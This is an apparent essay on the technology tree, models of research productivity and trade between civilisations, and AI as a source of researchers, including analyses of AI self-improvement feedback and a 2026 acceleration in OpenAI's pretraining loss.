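Nielsen said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody will ever explore most of the technology tree. Whether this contradicts Bostrom's expectation depends on how many ideas lead to each capability, because Nielsen was talking about ideas and Bostrom about capabilities.

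Suppose a civilisation discovers a random tenth of all possible ideas. If any one of 50 ideas is enough for a given capability, the chance of missing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. The civilisation would have about 99.5 percent of such capabilities, which is close to maturity, with nine tenths of the ideas still undiscovered. If each capability requires one particular idea, the civilisation would have only a tenth of them, and if each requires two particular ideas, only a hundredth.

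People have found many ways to light a room, so lighting belongs with the capabilities that are hard to miss. Public-key cryptography is a less clear case, because its several discoverers all relied on the same idea, a calculation that is hard to reverse. If many important capabilities have only one route to them, Nielsen's unexplored tree could contain some that people would badly want but never discover.

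### Choosing a path through the tree

If nobody can explore the whole tree, it matters which parts people choose. Nielsen dislikes technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive in a fixed order whatever people decide. He accepts it for simple early discoveries, such as counting, but expects people to have more choice over later ones. Even the way we write numbers may have been a choice. Another civilisation might arrange digits in two dimensions instead of in a line, and Nielsen wonders whether we have missed a simple system that works much better than decimals. Creatures that relied more on hearing than sight might have different kinds of ideas.

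Governments have already restricted some technologies. Nielsen's examples are the restrictions on the pesticide DDT and on the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, and the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In these cases governments acted after the technology existed, but he thinks they are getting closer to deciding in advance which technologies to avoid. Such decisions would fall under the second exception that Bostrom allowed for, in which people could develop a capability but never do.

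How people search also determines whether they miss some discoveries permanently. If each discovery opens two new problems, a civilisation that always works on the problem that has been open longest will eventually reach every problem. After about a million discoveries, though, it is only 20 steps from where it started, because the number of problems doubles at each step and 2²⁰ is about a million. A civilisation that always works on one of the two problems opened by its latest discovery will be a million steps from the start after a million discoveries, but it will have skipped about a million problems and will never return to them.

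In an endless tree, only the patient civilisation eventually makes every discovery, as the completion conjecture would require if each discovery were an important capability. But it would take longer than the age of the universe to reach some of the things the adventurous one finds. Real researchers combine the two approaches, and when fashion or funding concentrates them in one field, they behave more like the adventurous civilisation. If the tree is finite and small, the choice of approach affects only the order of discoveries, since any civilisation that keeps going will eventually find them all.

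### Trade between civilisations

Patel further concluded from Nielsen's view that if separate civilisations explore different parts of the tree, they will have technologies worth exchanging far into the future. If two civilisations each know 1,000 ideas and share 900 of them, each can learn 100 from the other. If they share only 100, each can learn 900, and they can also try 810,000 new pairs that combine an idea only one of them had with an idea only the other had. By contrast, two civilisations that had both reached technological maturity would have almost no new capabilities to offer each other.

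Nielsen imagined an alien version of GitHub, the website where programmers share code, containing all of another civilisation's algorithms. People would need a very long time to extract the new ideas from it. Biologists are already in a similar position with proteins, which evolution produced.

Nielsen agreed that such trade would make friendliness more rewarding, but he and Patel saw several limits to it. Ideas are hard to produce but easy to copy, so once one civilisation has sent an idea, it has nothing left to sell. Trade in goods that need special factories and skills would last longer, because those goods are harder to copy. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, provided each specialises in what it is relatively best at.

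Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that trade will happen or that both sides will do well from it. People don't trade with chimpanzees, and Nielsen thinks a large difference in power often leads the stronger side to dominate instead. Patel gave the example of horses, which must have a comparative advantage over cars in something. But roads that suited both would be very expensive, and a horse's work in San Francisco would not pay for its food and stable. A civilisation that is far behind could be in the same position, even if its part of the tree contains something valuable.

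Trade can raise the level of technology without preventing growth from fading. Suppose two equal civilisations with constant numbers of researchers share everything and stop duplicating each other's work. With φ at −2 and λ at 1, doubling the number of researchers eventually raises technology by a factor of the cube root of 2, or 26 percent. The gain would be larger if the civilisations had explored different parts of the tree, because each would bring ideas that the other had little chance of finding.

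### AI as a supply of researchers

Artificial intelligence could provide researchers whose number doesn't depend on birth rates, because companies can run as many copies of a program as their computers can handle. If AI systems can do everything that researchers do, a falling population need not lead to the stagnation of the Empty Planet scenario, and growth depends on how quickly the number of AI researchers increases.

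Suppose AI increases the effective number of researchers a hundredfold, and the number then stays constant. With λ at 1, technology advances along the same path a hundred times faster. If growth had been 1 percent a year with φ at −2, technology would rise by 59 percent in one year instead of a century. Growth would still fade, as it would after any one-time increase in researchers, however large. Technology would reach 3.1 times its starting level after 10 years and 6.7 times after 100. If researchers duplicate one another's work and λ is 0.75, progress is only about 32 times faster.

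Now suppose the number of AI researchers keeps growing by 30 percent a year. Technological growth then settles at 10 percent a year. If there is a ceiling at ten times today's level, technology will come close to it within a few decades. If there isn't, 10 percent growth can continue for as long as the number of AI researchers keeps rising, which would eventually depend on energy and materials for computers.

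AI makes it more urgent to know which picture is right. With human researchers alone, a ceiling might be thousands of years away, and a shrinking population might cause stagnation first. But people alive today could find out whether there is a ceiling if there were enough AI researchers.

AI systems may also help to improve AI, which would restore the feedback that ended when richer people began having fewer children. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought divides this feedback into three stages. More capable AI does more research on AI, this work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement is larger than the last when computing power stays fixed. If each doubling of research effort leads to improvements worth another 0.8 doublings, an initial doubling grows to a total of five, a 32-fold increase.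 If it leads to 1.2 further doublings, progress accelerates until something else limits it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Growth in the computing power used for training had not sped up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme claim about bottlenecks, that extra research labour hardly helps unless computing power grows faster too. The finding doesn't test the more moderate claim, that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit progress to several times its present speed. Davidson now thinks accelerating progress is more likely, but says the outcome is still uncertain.

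### A measured acceleration

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text before they receive further training. A lower loss means the model gave a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

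The steep fall may partly reflect delayed progress that would otherwise have been more even, in which case it may not last. The LessWrong contributor gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used computing power that it had previously been unable to use well.

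The measure also misses much of the improvement in what models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Most of the improvement came from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. When Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, its chief science officer made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since the sample of code was small.

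Even if the acceleration is entirely real, it doesn't show which picture is right, because it measures only output and OpenAI did not publish the research effort behind each model. If effort rose more than sevenfold, research productivity fell even as progress accelerated. The data also track a single narrow metric, the same flaw Nielsen saw in the figures for computer chips, so they would miss new fields that AI research has opened.

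Pretraining loss also has a floor, because no model can perfectly predict what a programmer will type next. Progress on this one measure must therefore eventually stop in both the finite-pool and the generative picture, however much remains to be discovered about AI.

We would also expect progress to accelerate in the early part of an S-curve. Suppose a technology would double every year if it had no ceiling, but has one at 100 times its starting level. After three years it has reached 7.5 times that level, compared with 8 times without a ceiling, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After seven years it has reached 56 times instead of 128. By then the ceiling's effect is obvious, but more than half of the possible progress has already happened.
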